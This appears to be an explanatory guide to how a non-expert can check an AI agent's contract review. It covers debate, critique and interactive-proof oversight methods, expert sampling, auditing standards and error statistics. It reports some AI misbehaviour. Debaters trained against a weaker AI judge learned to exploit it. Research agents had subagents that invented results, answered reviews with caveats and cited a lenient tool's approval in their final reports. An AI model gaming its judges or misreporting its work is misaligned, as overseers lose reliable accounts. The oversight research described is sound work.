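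In these tests, the debaters could help just by quoting passages that the judge had not seen. When the judge could read the text too, debate had less of an advantage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate brought smaller gains over consultancy on these tasks, and when nothing was hidden from the judges, they did not consistently do better with debate than without help. The firm's employee is somewhere between a judge who can't see the text and one who has read it, because the employee can open any of the 400 contracts but has probably not read them all.

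### Debate with people as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people without expertise in the subject. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides, with three contributions of up to 100 words each. Each participant picked a statement and rated their confidence, then did both again after reading one debate.

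| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read one debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read one debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read one debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The consultant made people more confident but no more accurate. Group votes were the most accurate, although the researchers calculated them afterwards by grouping participants who had read debates. In another group, discussion with other participants did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion.

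The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks because guessing alone would have brought accuracy to 50%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged single debates, with 38 right before and 53 right after, and 53 out of 92 is itself compatible with guessing (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%). The change within the group was statistically significant, so debate corrected more mistaken beliefs than it created, but people were still wrong about four times in ten after reading one.

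People's confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Those who read debates alone or before a group discussion judged correctly 61% of the time. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of their judgements were that confident.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and most others barely changed. Carro and colleagues suggest the facts were probably in the models' training data, so debate could add little. For these questions, asking GPT-5.2 directly would have been far more reliable than having a person judge a debate. Debate is more useful when no available model can be relied on for the answer, but the experiment did not test people on such questions.

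### One critique instead of a debate

An agent usually gives one answer, with no second AI system defending the opposite. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a format better suited to this situation. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, with reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the judge received only the solver's solution and argument. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with known answers.

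The researchers tried five pairs of strong and weak models. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of its scores on right and wrong solutions, by 14 to 16 points (7 points for one pair with a simpler prompt). In the other two, it made no difference. Where the critic helped, it was mainly because judges accepted wrong solutions less often, with the rate falling by 7 to 10 percentage points.

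In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's comments, which it summarised instead. People could easily make the same mistake, though Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

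The judges did about as well without the later rounds of rebuttals, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation. These judges were all AI models. In earlier work that the paper cites, critiques written by models also helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes invented problems.

### Experts who settle their disagreement

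A debater has to keep defending an answer even after the other side has shown it to be wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that rule in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They used 620 graduate-level multiple-choice questions that one of two AI models had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. The models had up to five turns to find the *crux*, the premise or step their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

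| What the weak judge had | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A discussion to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Debate did worse than showing the judge two independent arguments. The better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so a judge who always followed it would have beaten every method in the table. But an operator generally doesn't know which model is better on a given question.

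The judge contributed very little to the 62.1%. The two models agreed in at least 96% of the discussions, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of its errors therefore came from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, where the model that had been right gave up its answer. To a non-expert, these discussions look the same as ones that ended in the correct answer.

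The choice of questions also helped, because the test left out those that both models initially got wrong. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with resolution, probably because they could follow the competing arguments. The crux of the models' disagreement may be more useful to the firm than the agreement they reach. For example, two models might disagree about whether a notice was late, then discover that one counted the notice period from the day the notice was sent and the other from the day it was received. The employee can then look in the contract for the wording that sets the start of the period.

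### Questioning one model until the evidence is enough

The employee can't tell from any of these methods how much argument is enough. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) address this in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* with the *interactive proof*, a method from theoretical computer science. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks questions until it has grounds to accept. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person, who can make mistakes.

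Two numbers describe each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

A false claim fails if the person does the check properly and the check exposes the error, which together happen with probability at least c(1 − q). The chance that it passes is therefore at most

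b = 1 − c(1 − q)

One failed check ends the review. If a false claim passes each check with probability at most b, it passes n checks with probability at most bⁿ. The person accepts the claim once bⁿ falls below a limit set in advance, such as 5%.

In the worked example, a model claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. The person can check this by combining the tables with a random column of zeros and ones and seeing whether the results match, which takes far less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so q is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person carries out each check correctly about 99% of the time and that an honest model gives a usable answer 99% of the time.

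| Checks passed | A false claim gets this far in at most | A true claim gets this far in at least |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.4% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The right-hand column falls because each extra check gives the model or the person another chance to make a mistake on a true claim. Doing the whole multiplication once would be an exact but longer test. Under the same assumptions about human effort, the person would get it wrong about 6% of the time, so five small checks protect better against a false claim than one complete check. If the full multiplication were easier than assumed, the complete check would also meet the 5% limit.

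### What the repeated rounds depend on

The checks don't have to be independent of one another, but each bound must hold whatever has happened in the conversation so far, not just on average. Suppose a reader catches half of all false claims because they always spot one kind of error and never another. Half of the false claims will still pass after five checks, although multiplying the five miss rates of 0.5 together would give about 3%.

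The random column provides the guarantee in the multiplication example because the model commits to its answer before it sees the column. A free conversation has no such guarantee, since the model's replies influence which questions come next. The person can follow up on suspicious replies and still keep a bound by reserving a fixed share of the checks for random ones, but only the random checks count toward that bound.

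Random checking takes an impractical number of checks when a claim could be false in just one place. In another example, a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the person checks one at random each time, correctly in 90% of cases. If only one requirement is broken, the schedule must pass 332 checks before the risk of accepting it falls below 5%. Checking all 100 once would be much quicker. By the same formula, the firm would need about 1,330 random checks to reach that level of risk if a single entry among its 400 contracts were wrong. Random checks are far better at exposing a list with many errors.

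Expertise affects the result through c. If a check requires the employee to recognise an invalid notice, and they would do this properly only one time in ten (c = 0.1), a false claim could still pass five checks 77% of the time when q is 0.5. If they could never do it, b would be 1 and adding rounds would not help.

Nobody has yet measured these bounds with human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, but without the formal acceptance rule. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any change to the answer. On 513 harder questions, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no longer a sign that an answer was right. This may be because it lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged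 only what it partly understood.

### Both sides can miss the same flaw

Debate works only if the opposing model can detect the flaw. If both models miss that the governing law restricts automatic renewal, they will argue about something else and the employee won't hear about the restriction. Correlated errors like this also limit panels of AI judges. The experiments partly hide this problem because one of the two answers was always right, whereas in real work both may be wrong.

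Using models from different developers helps somewhat. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates. When all seven ran on the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. In mixed panels, they gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%, so discussion favoured the truth. The judges in mixed panels also had different personas, which may explain part of the difference. Giving the critic the lawyer's checklist can also supply knowledge that both models lack.

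### Arguments too long or too difficult to follow

A debater can hide a false step in an argument so long that the judge loses track. The usual reply is that the judge needs to check only the disputed step, which works when the opponent can isolate and explain it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) designed a form of debate meant to protect the honest side against persuasive arguments that are hard to evaluate, but their result is theoretical. The debates that people judged in the October experiment were at most 600 words long.

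Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a harder version of this objection in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider AI agents that do safety research, where some arguments may rest on concepts that no human reviewer can follow. A lawyer can follow the concepts in contract law, but the firm's employee could find a dispute over the meaning of two judgments just as impossible to settle.

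### The small questions still need judgement

Breaking a question into smaller ones doesn't always remove the need for expertise. A debate about a notice may come down to whether "in writing" includes e-mail under the contract's governing law, which is a short question that a layperson still can't answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current methods assume a person can answer each part clearly and correctly, though experts may disagree about some parts. Splitting the question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of difficult research.

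The answers then have to be combined. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020), each judge saw only one step of an argument. Some caught invalid arguments, but judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The answers can also share an assumption. Ten findings that each support the validity of the 18 notices would be weak evidence if all ten assumed the wrong governing law.

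A question the firm can't answer is still a useful result, because a lawyer can answer "does e-mail count as writing here?" much faster than "are these notices all right?"

### The better persuader may win

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A judge who responds more to skill than to truth could favor the AI that argues better, even when it is wrong.

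Debate gives a non-expert judge some protection against being misled, because both sides can be equally skilled and the one with the truth has better material. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges, which supports this, but their debaters had a text to quote from. Matching the debaters' skill doesn't help if the judge has a predictable weakness, such as a preference for confident language. In recent training experiments that Carro and colleagues cite, debaters rewarded by a weaker AI judge learned to exploit it.

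Consultancy is more vulnerable to persuasion, since the person hears only one side. In the interactive-proof method, the person disregards eloquence and counts an answer as evidence only if it leads to a check that they carry out and the claim passes.

### What an operator can do with this now

The firm should not count the agent's defence of its own work as a check. Asking the agent to explain an entry can help the employee find the right clause, but the October experiment gives no reason to expect that hearing one adviser argue improves decisions.

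A single critique is the most practical step. The firm can give a capable model from another developer the instruction, one of the contracts and the notice the agent sent, and ask whether the notice would end the contract. The model should cite the clause and page behind each objection. The employee then checks the contract and sorts the objections into those the text confirms, those it contradicts and those that depend on the law, which go to a lawyer. With 18 notices, this would probably take less than a day.

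Before relying on the critic, the firm should test it as it would test an AI judge, using a few faulty notices and a few sound ones to see whether the critic tells them apart better than the employee does.

A full debate makes more sense for a single important decision, such as whether to rely on a notice that ends the firm's largest contract. Three colleagues could each read the debate, write down an answer and how confident they are in it, and vote without discussing it. If two models give different answers, the employee can instead ask them to identify the main point their disagreement depends on, and then check that point. Any agreement the models reach isn't proof that they are right.

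Researchers have not tested debate as a way for a non-expert to check hours of work by an agent. In these experiments, the human judges chose between two short statements, and the AI judges worked on multiple-choice questions, programming problems and puzzles. Bowkis and colleagues list a similar study among those still to be done, in which non-experts would use such methods on tasks that experts can grade. Real disputes also don't come with two prepared answers. A notice might be defective but still end the contract if the supplier accepts it, and a debater assigned to argue "valid" or "invalid" may have no reason to mention that.

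## Having an expert check a sample

Some questions about the 18 notices need a lawyer, no matter how many AI systems have argued about them. The firm can afford a few days of a lawyer's time, but not enough to cover the whole folder. If each contract takes 15 minutes to read (an invented figure, like the others in this example), all 400 would take 100 hours, and a sample of 59 would take about 15. The employee has to find a suitable lawyer, choose which contracts the lawyer reads, and work out what the findings mean for the rest.

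### Choosing an expert without being one

A person who can't judge a termination notice can't directly judge a lawyer's opinion of it either. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice could reasonably use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust.

| Evidence | What the firm could look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
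| The experts' arguments | Which lawyer answers the other's objections | Polish and coaching can pass for knowledge |
| Agreement from other experts | A second opinion | The second lawyer may have followed the first |
| Appraisals by people who know the field, including credentials | A licence or specialist accreditation | A licence may cover all of law, not this type of contract |
| Interests and biases | Who pays the lawyer and what they stand to gain | A whole profession can share a bias |
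| Track record | How the lawyer's earlier advice turned out | It is often hard to obtain |

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. He points out that a novice may be unable to judge an answer when the expert gives it but able to check it easily later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether a prediction was right. Similarly, the firm can ask a lawyer's former clients whether the contracts the lawyer helped them end stayed ended.

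The firm may not find any such clients. Goldman admits that a juror, for example, cannot look up the records of rival expert witnesses. But once people have confirmed that some experts are reliable, they have a reason to trust the people those experts train and certify. This is one argument for relying on a licence.

A second opinion is worth less than it seems if the second expert follows the first. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim H. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds evidence only if

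P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

In other words, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A lawyer who reads the first lawyer's memo and signs it without checking doesn't meet this condition. One who reads the contract before the memo, or who looks for faults in the memo and finds none, probably does.

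An expert's interests are easier for a layperson to investigate. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In the contract example, a lawyer recommended by the company that sells the agent has a reason to find few errors, while one who hopes to be paid for redoing all 400 contracts has a reason to find many. Paying a fixed fee for checking the sample and having someone else do any follow-up work would remove the incentive to find many errors.

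A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, also argues that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but that they gain less from assessing the experts than Goldman thinks. The firm's task is easier because it only needs to find one competent lawyer with no stake in the answer, rather than choose between two experts who contradict each other.

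### How auditors rely on specialists

Auditors often depend on work they couldn't do themselves, such as an engineer's estimate of an oil reserve. Their professional standards describe how to use such work. ISA 620 is the international standard, and AS 1210 applies to audits regulated by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

Under AS 1210, auditors first look at the specialist's licence or accreditation, reputation, and experience with the type of work, including the specialty within the field, and shouldn't use someone who lacks sufficient skill. The firm therefore needs a lawyer who works with supplier contracts under the right country's law, rather than one who excels in another specialty such as divorce.

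Auditors then check the specialist's objectivity by looking for employment, financial, family or other ties to the audited company. If they find a tie that affects objectivity, they either test the specialist's data, assumptions and methods more thoroughly or hire another specialist. PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) also distinguishes specialists who work for the company from those the auditor employs or engages, and different rules apply to each.

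Before the work starts, the auditor and specialist agree in writing on who is responsible for testing the data, assessing the assumptions and choosing the methods. They also agree on whether the specialist will test somebody else's estimate or produce an independent one. The agreement requires a report on the specialist's work and findings. For the contracts, an independent answer is better, so the lawyer writes down whether each contract renews before seeing the agent's answer.

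When the report arrives, the auditor still has to evaluate it. Masomo Msingi's *International Standard on Auditing 620*, a reprint of the standard, lists what to consider:

- whether the findings are relevant, reasonable and consistent with other evidence;
- whether any significant assumptions and methods are relevant and reasonable;
- whether any significant source data is relevant, complete and accurate.

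This takes some knowledge of the subject. The British version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 620* (2019), includes a separate step for understanding the expert's field. The employee would gain a little of that understanding by spending an hour going through two or three contracts with the lawyer before the review.

How much checking is enough depends on the case. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) amended its auditing standard ISA 620 in January to fit new ethical rules on using outside experts. Under the amended standard, auditors decide how much to check by considering the risk of a serious error, how much the audit relies on the expert's work, their experience with the expert's earlier work, and whether relevant ethical requirements cover the use of experts.

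### Which of these steps work for an AI agent

AS 1210 defines a specialist as a person or firm, so auditors can't use the standard to approve an AI agent. But most of its steps suggest useful ways to check an agent's work.

| Auditor's step | Checking the lawyer | Checking the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Licence, relevant experience, reputation | Results on known-answer contracts like the real ones |
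| Objectivity | Ties to the suppliers or the agent's seller | Someone other than the agent judges its work |
| Source data | The lawyer gets the whole contract and its amendments | The run record shows the agent received them |
| Assumptions | The lawyer states which law applies and when notice takes effect | The agent lists the same assumptions for the lawyer to judge |
| Methods | How the lawyer decides that a contract renews | Whether the agent read each contract or searched for keywords |
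| Consistency | Findings fit the firm's payments and suppliers' replies | The same comparison |

The source-data step carries over best, because an employee without legal training can check whether the folder contains every amendment the contracts mention and whether the agent opened them. The employee can also check that the agent states its assumptions and methods, but a lawyer has to decide whether they are reasonable.

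The usual ways of judging a human expert's competence apply only partly to an AI agent. A lawyer's licence and experience remain relevant from one job to the next, but the company behind an agent can replace the underlying model overnight. Good results from last spring are then weak evidence about the current version. The usual questions about objectivity are also less useful, because the agent may have no financial ties. It has no professional duty to disclose a conflict of interest.

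AS 1210 also gives examples of findings that ordinarily call for more work, such as work that departs from the instructions, a report with disclaimers that limit its use, and conclusions that conflict with the work's own results. These examples apply to an agent almost unchanged. If the agent's list ends with "based on the documents that could be read", the employee should find out which documents the agent couldn't read.

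### How many contracts the lawyer should read

Suppose a share p of the agent's answers is wrong. A randomly chosen answer is right with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large a clean sample must be, set this chance to 5% and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.05 this gives 58.4, so the lawyer needs to read 59 contracts and find no errors. For p = 0.01 the number is 299. The firm can then say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p. This means that a sample with no errors would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate were p or higher, which is different from a 95% probability that this particular list has an error rate below p.

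The formula treats the batch as endless. In a folder of 400, every correct answer the lawyer reads leaves a higher share of errors among the rest, so a clean sample is stronger evidence. If D of the 400 answers are wrong, the exact chance of finding none of them in a sample of n is

C(400 − D, n) / C(400, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table gives the smallest sample for which this chance is no more than 5%.

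| Error rate to rule out | Wrong answers in 400 | Sample from a very large batch | Sample from 400 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 40 | 29 | 28 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 55 |
| 1% | 4 | 299 | 211 |
| 0.25% | 1 | 1,197 | 380 |

The correction hardly matters for small samples, and 59 remains a convenient target for this folder. The correction matters a great deal for low error rates. Under the simple formula, the expert would have to check 1,197 contracts to rule out even one error, three times as many as the firm has.

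Both calculations assume a random sample. The employee can number the contracts from 1 to 400 and have a spreadsheet pick 59 numbers. Taking the first 59 files in the folder isn't random, because the files may be sorted by name or date. Letting the lawyer choose the short contracts isn't random either. The agent must also finish its list before the employee draws the sample, so that it can't correct only the contracts in the sample.

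They also depend on the lawyer missing nothing, which is unlikely. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues from psychological research that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If the lawyer catches a share c of the errors they read, p in the simple formula becomes c × p. If c is 0.8, ruling out a 5% error rate takes 74 contracts instead of 59. If c is 0.44, the share of errors that experts caught in the teaching-video experiment, it takes 135. This correction works only if every error has the same chance of being caught. A larger sample won't reveal a kind of error that the lawyer never recognises.

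### What seven errors in 59 mean

In the invented example, the lawyer reads 59 random contracts and finds that the agent got 7 wrong. The estimated error rate is 7/59, or about 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 23%. That implies about 47 wrong answers in the whole folder, though there could be as few as 24 or as many as 90. Accounting for the lawyer having read a seventh of the folder would narrow the interval slightly.

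The lawyer's figure is close to the 13% from the earlier correction of the AI judge's count. The lawyer's is better because it comes from the real contracts and doesn't depend on an uncertain catch rate for the judge. If the lawyer read another 59 and found 7 more errors, the interval would narrow to about 7% to 19%. The firm already knows that the list has many errors, so it has to decide whether this extra precision would change what it does.

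Correcting the seven wrong answers still leaves about 40 errors among the 341 contracts the lawyer didn't read. The causes of the seven errors show where to look for more. If five of them involve contracts that run from the date of first delivery, which the agent mistook for the date of signature, the employee can have the agent redo every contract with that wording.

The firm then needs a new random sample, since the list has changed since the old one was drawn. But it shouldn't keep making small changes and drawing samples until one comes back clean. If each sample has a 5% chance of passing a bad list, a bad list has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

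The overall error rate can also hide a difference between the 62 contracts that the agent listed as renewing and the other 338. A random sample of 59 will contain about 9 of the 62 and about 50 of the 338. The lawyer can't learn much about the 62 from nine contracts. If the firm wants a separate error rate for each group, the lawyer has to sample each group separately.

After the review, the 59 answers can serve as known-answer items for the next agent or AI judge.

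### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many errors the first one missed, using a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose that two lawyers read the same 59 contracts without seeing each other's notes. One finds 6 errors and the other finds 5, and 4 of these are the same. Together they have found 7 different errors. The second lawyer caught 4 of the first lawyer's 6, which suggests a catch rate of two-thirds. If the 5 errors that the second lawyer found are two-thirds of the total, the total is

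6 × 5 / 4 = 7.5

They therefore missed an estimated half an error between them. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and one more or one fewer shared error would change it considerably. With 3 errors in common instead of 4, the estimated total would be 10.

The method assumes that one lawyer's chance of catching an error doesn't depend on whether the other caught it. In practice, some errors are obvious to any lawyer and others are hard for all of them to spot. Suppose the 59 contracts contain another five errors that depend on a recent court ruling neither lawyer has heard of. The lawyers would still find 6 and 5 errors, with 4 in common, and the formula would still give 7.5, although the true number is at least 12. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low because the errors they hide add to the total without changing any of the three numbers in the formula.

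Copying has a similar effect. If the second lawyer acts as Goldman's uncritical follower, reading the first one's notes and reporting the same 6 errors, the formula gives 6 × 6 / 6 = 6, as if nobody had missed anything. The firm should choose a second reviewer from another practice, ideally with different experience, and collect both sets of notes before the two talk.

The estimate can also be too high. If one lawyer concentrates on dates and the other on addresses, they will find few of the same errors, even if each is thorough. If they find none of the same errors, the formula would divide by zero. So both lawyers should look for the same things and use the same definition of an error.

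### Adding the contracts where a mistake would cost most

A random sample is good for estimating how common errors are, but poor for finding a few particular ones. Suppose two of the 400 contracts contain mistakes that would cost the firm more than all the other mistakes combined. A random sample of 59 will include neither contract 73% of the time, so the firm could lose the money even if the sample is clean and the error rate is low.

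The employee needs no legal knowledge to choose further contracts for the lawyer by how much is at stake. The firm's accounts show the annual fees, and the contracts usually state the length of a renewal and any exit fee. The lawyer should read all 18 notices with their contracts, since the firm can't unsend them. The lawyer should then read the most expensive contracts that the agent marked as not renewing, because a mistake there would commit the firm to another term without anyone noticing.

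Contracts chosen by stakes have to stay out of the error rate. If the lawyer finds 7 errors in the random 59 and 9 in 30 of these, combining them gives 16 in 89, or 18%, which doesn't describe the folder or any other group the firm cares about. The estimate for the folder is still 7 in 59, or 12%, and the other 9 errors are problems to fix.

### Searching for confident mistakes

An expert can start with the answers an agent expressed doubt about, but this will miss errors it made without any sign of doubt. To find such errors in an automatic classifier, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) asked people in *Beat the Machine* to look for cases it would get wrong, and paid them more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. People found more errors this way than standard methods did, and many more in which the classifier was confident. The cases also tended to form coherent groups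 that the classifier had missed entirely, rather than being isolated oddities.

After the random sample, the firm can have the lawyer spend two hours looking for entries that the agent marked as certain but got badly wrong. The lawyer can search the folder for things that tend to cause trouble, such as side letters, contracts in another language or suppliers that have changed hands. This lets the lawyer use experience to choose which contracts to read, which a random sample doesn't allow.

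Paying the lawyer a bonus for each serious mistake found would follow the original design, but it would also give the lawyer a reason to exaggerate. The employee should at least ask for the passage that proves each mistake. If two hours of searching turn up nothing, that is mildly reassuring, but no formula turns it into an error rate. Classifiers are also simpler than agents, and an agent's stated certainty may not mean much.

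### What experts found in two AI-written research papers

A recent experiment is a good test of what experts add to other checks. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether changes to a language model's internal weights can measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

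The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one software fault that the researchers fixed. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. An operator who asked only whether the agents had done these things would have been satisfied. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

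The experts' main objections required knowledge of the field. Viet Nguyen wrote that the paper on detectors concluded that no signal from inside the model could work because the few it tried had not. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa objected that the agent in the personality study had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied. The agent had also trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words, which could make the agent's control over the model look better than it was.

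Finding other faults took no expertise. Both papers ran onto a tenth page although the limit was nine, and only one agent used the paid reviewing tool that the researchers had provided for both. Each agent spent less than half its budget for model use. The researchers had also told the agents how long to explore the question before settling on an approach. The agent in the personality study planned 42 hours for this and stopped after about 5.

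AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the authors. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review procedure never recommended acceptance. But it listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. It was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, which would have given the wrong impression to an operator who read nothing else.

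### What the experts saw

The authors graded the finished papers using a conference review form, knowing that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues don't mention giving them the code or logs for the grading. Nguyen seems to have worked from the paper alone. In his review, he guessed that some of its engineering details came from the agent's code, and he asked which of two detectors had produced the results in a table, because the main text and the appendix described different ones.

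Other members of the team read the logs, which showed things the papers didn't. In five cases, a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent had caught it before the final draft. The logs also showed when each agent gave up on its ideas. The team found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better. The papers described the research honestly, but it took experts to see how poor the research was.

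These reviews are limited because they cover only two papers and the reviewers had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Africa remarked in passing that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's. Both reviewers also co-authored the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have published the reviews so that others can judge them. A second run of the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, produced many of the same faults.

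Reviewers who knew less about the exact question might have been less biased, but also less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. They suggest that a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may be unable to establish whether a finding is correct. This is a good reason to look for the narrow experience that AS 1210 mentions, even if it means choosing a less prominent lawyer.

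An expert can examine the agent's steps as well as its result. For *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce published astrophysics research, the researchers who wrote the original papers evaluated the agents' traces, the records of what they did. The firm's lawyer needs each complete contract in the sample with its amendments, and each notice as the supplier received it, with the address and date, but doesn't need the log of all 400 reviews. Without these documents, the lawyer can judge only whether the agent's summary is plausible. For the contracts the agent got wrong, the employee can add the relevant log entries, which may show whether the agent misread a clause or never received it.

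### Asking what the checklist left out

If the lawyer marks the 59 contracts against a checklist, the error rate describes only the kinds of error on that list, even if another lawyer wrote it. The employee should therefore also ask open questions, preferably before the lawyer sees the checklist:

- Is there anything here you would have checked that we didn't ask about?
- Which of these 18 notices would you not have sent?
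- What documents would you expect to see that aren't in the folder?
- Which of the problems you found matter most?

Reviewers of the AI-written papers raised several points that a checklist based on the agents' own claims would probably have missed. One reviewer, Africa, wanted a missing comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions. Another, Nguyen, asked why the agent had rebuilt a rival detector when the original code was public. Neither point concerns a false statement in the paper. The reviewers noticed what was missing because they knew what such a paper normally contains.

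In the contract example, the lawyer might mention that one supplier merged with another company last year, and that the notice names a company that no longer exists. The checklist has no item for this. Once the employee knows about it, they can look up all 18 suppliers in the public company register in about an hour. The lawyer also has to recheck the 59 contracts for this problem, because the 12% doesn't include errors of this kind.

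## Deciding whether to accept the work

After these checks, the employee still has to decide what to do with the agent's 400 entries and 18 notices. An entry fails its acceptance condition if the agent classified a contract it never opened or quoted a clause that isn't in the file, and good results elsewhere don't make up for that. Entries that passed every check the firm could run are harder to decide on, because some of them are still wrong.

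### The chance that an entry is wrong after it passes

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For an entry that a checker has passed, it gives

P(wrong | passed) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of entries that were wrong before the check, c is the checker's catch rate and f is its false alarm rate. For the firm's AI judge these were 13%, 40% and 2%. They are invented, like all the contract figures and costs below.

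Suppose 13% of 400 contract entries, or 52, are wrong. The judge misses 60% of the wrong entries, about 31, and passes about 341 of the 348 correct ones. So about 31 of the 372 entries it passes are wrong, or 8.4%. It flags the other 28 entries, and about 21 of those are wrong.

To work out the effect of a pass from another checker, the employee uses 8.4% as the new p. If the new checker has the same rates and makes its mistakes independently, the chance of an error falls to 5.3%. If it has the same blind spots, it passes exactly the same entries and the chance stays at 8.4%. The employee sees two passes in both cases, so can't tell from the passes alone which figure applies.

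Most pairs of checkers fall between these two cases. The benefit of adding a second checker depends on how many of the first one's misses it catches. If it catches only 20% of them, the chance of an error falls to 6.9%. The firm can estimate that share by giving both checkers the same known errors, but the estimate would be rough because it would be based on only the 12 errors its judge missed in a test of 20.

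The catch rate also has to be the rate at which the check catches the error in question. A mail log can confirm that a notice went out, but it looks the same whether or not the notice is valid. So c equals f, the formula returns p, and the employee has learned nothing about the notice's validity.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a wrong entry costs the firm £500 on average, and a lawyer charges £40 to check a contract and misses nothing.

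| Plan | Cost of checking | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No check | £0 | £26,000 | £26,000 |
| AI checker alone | Its price | £15,600 | £15,600 plus its price |
| Lawyer reads all 400 | £16,000 | £0 | £16,000 |
| Lawyer reads the 100 costliest | £4,000 | £7,800 | £11,800 |

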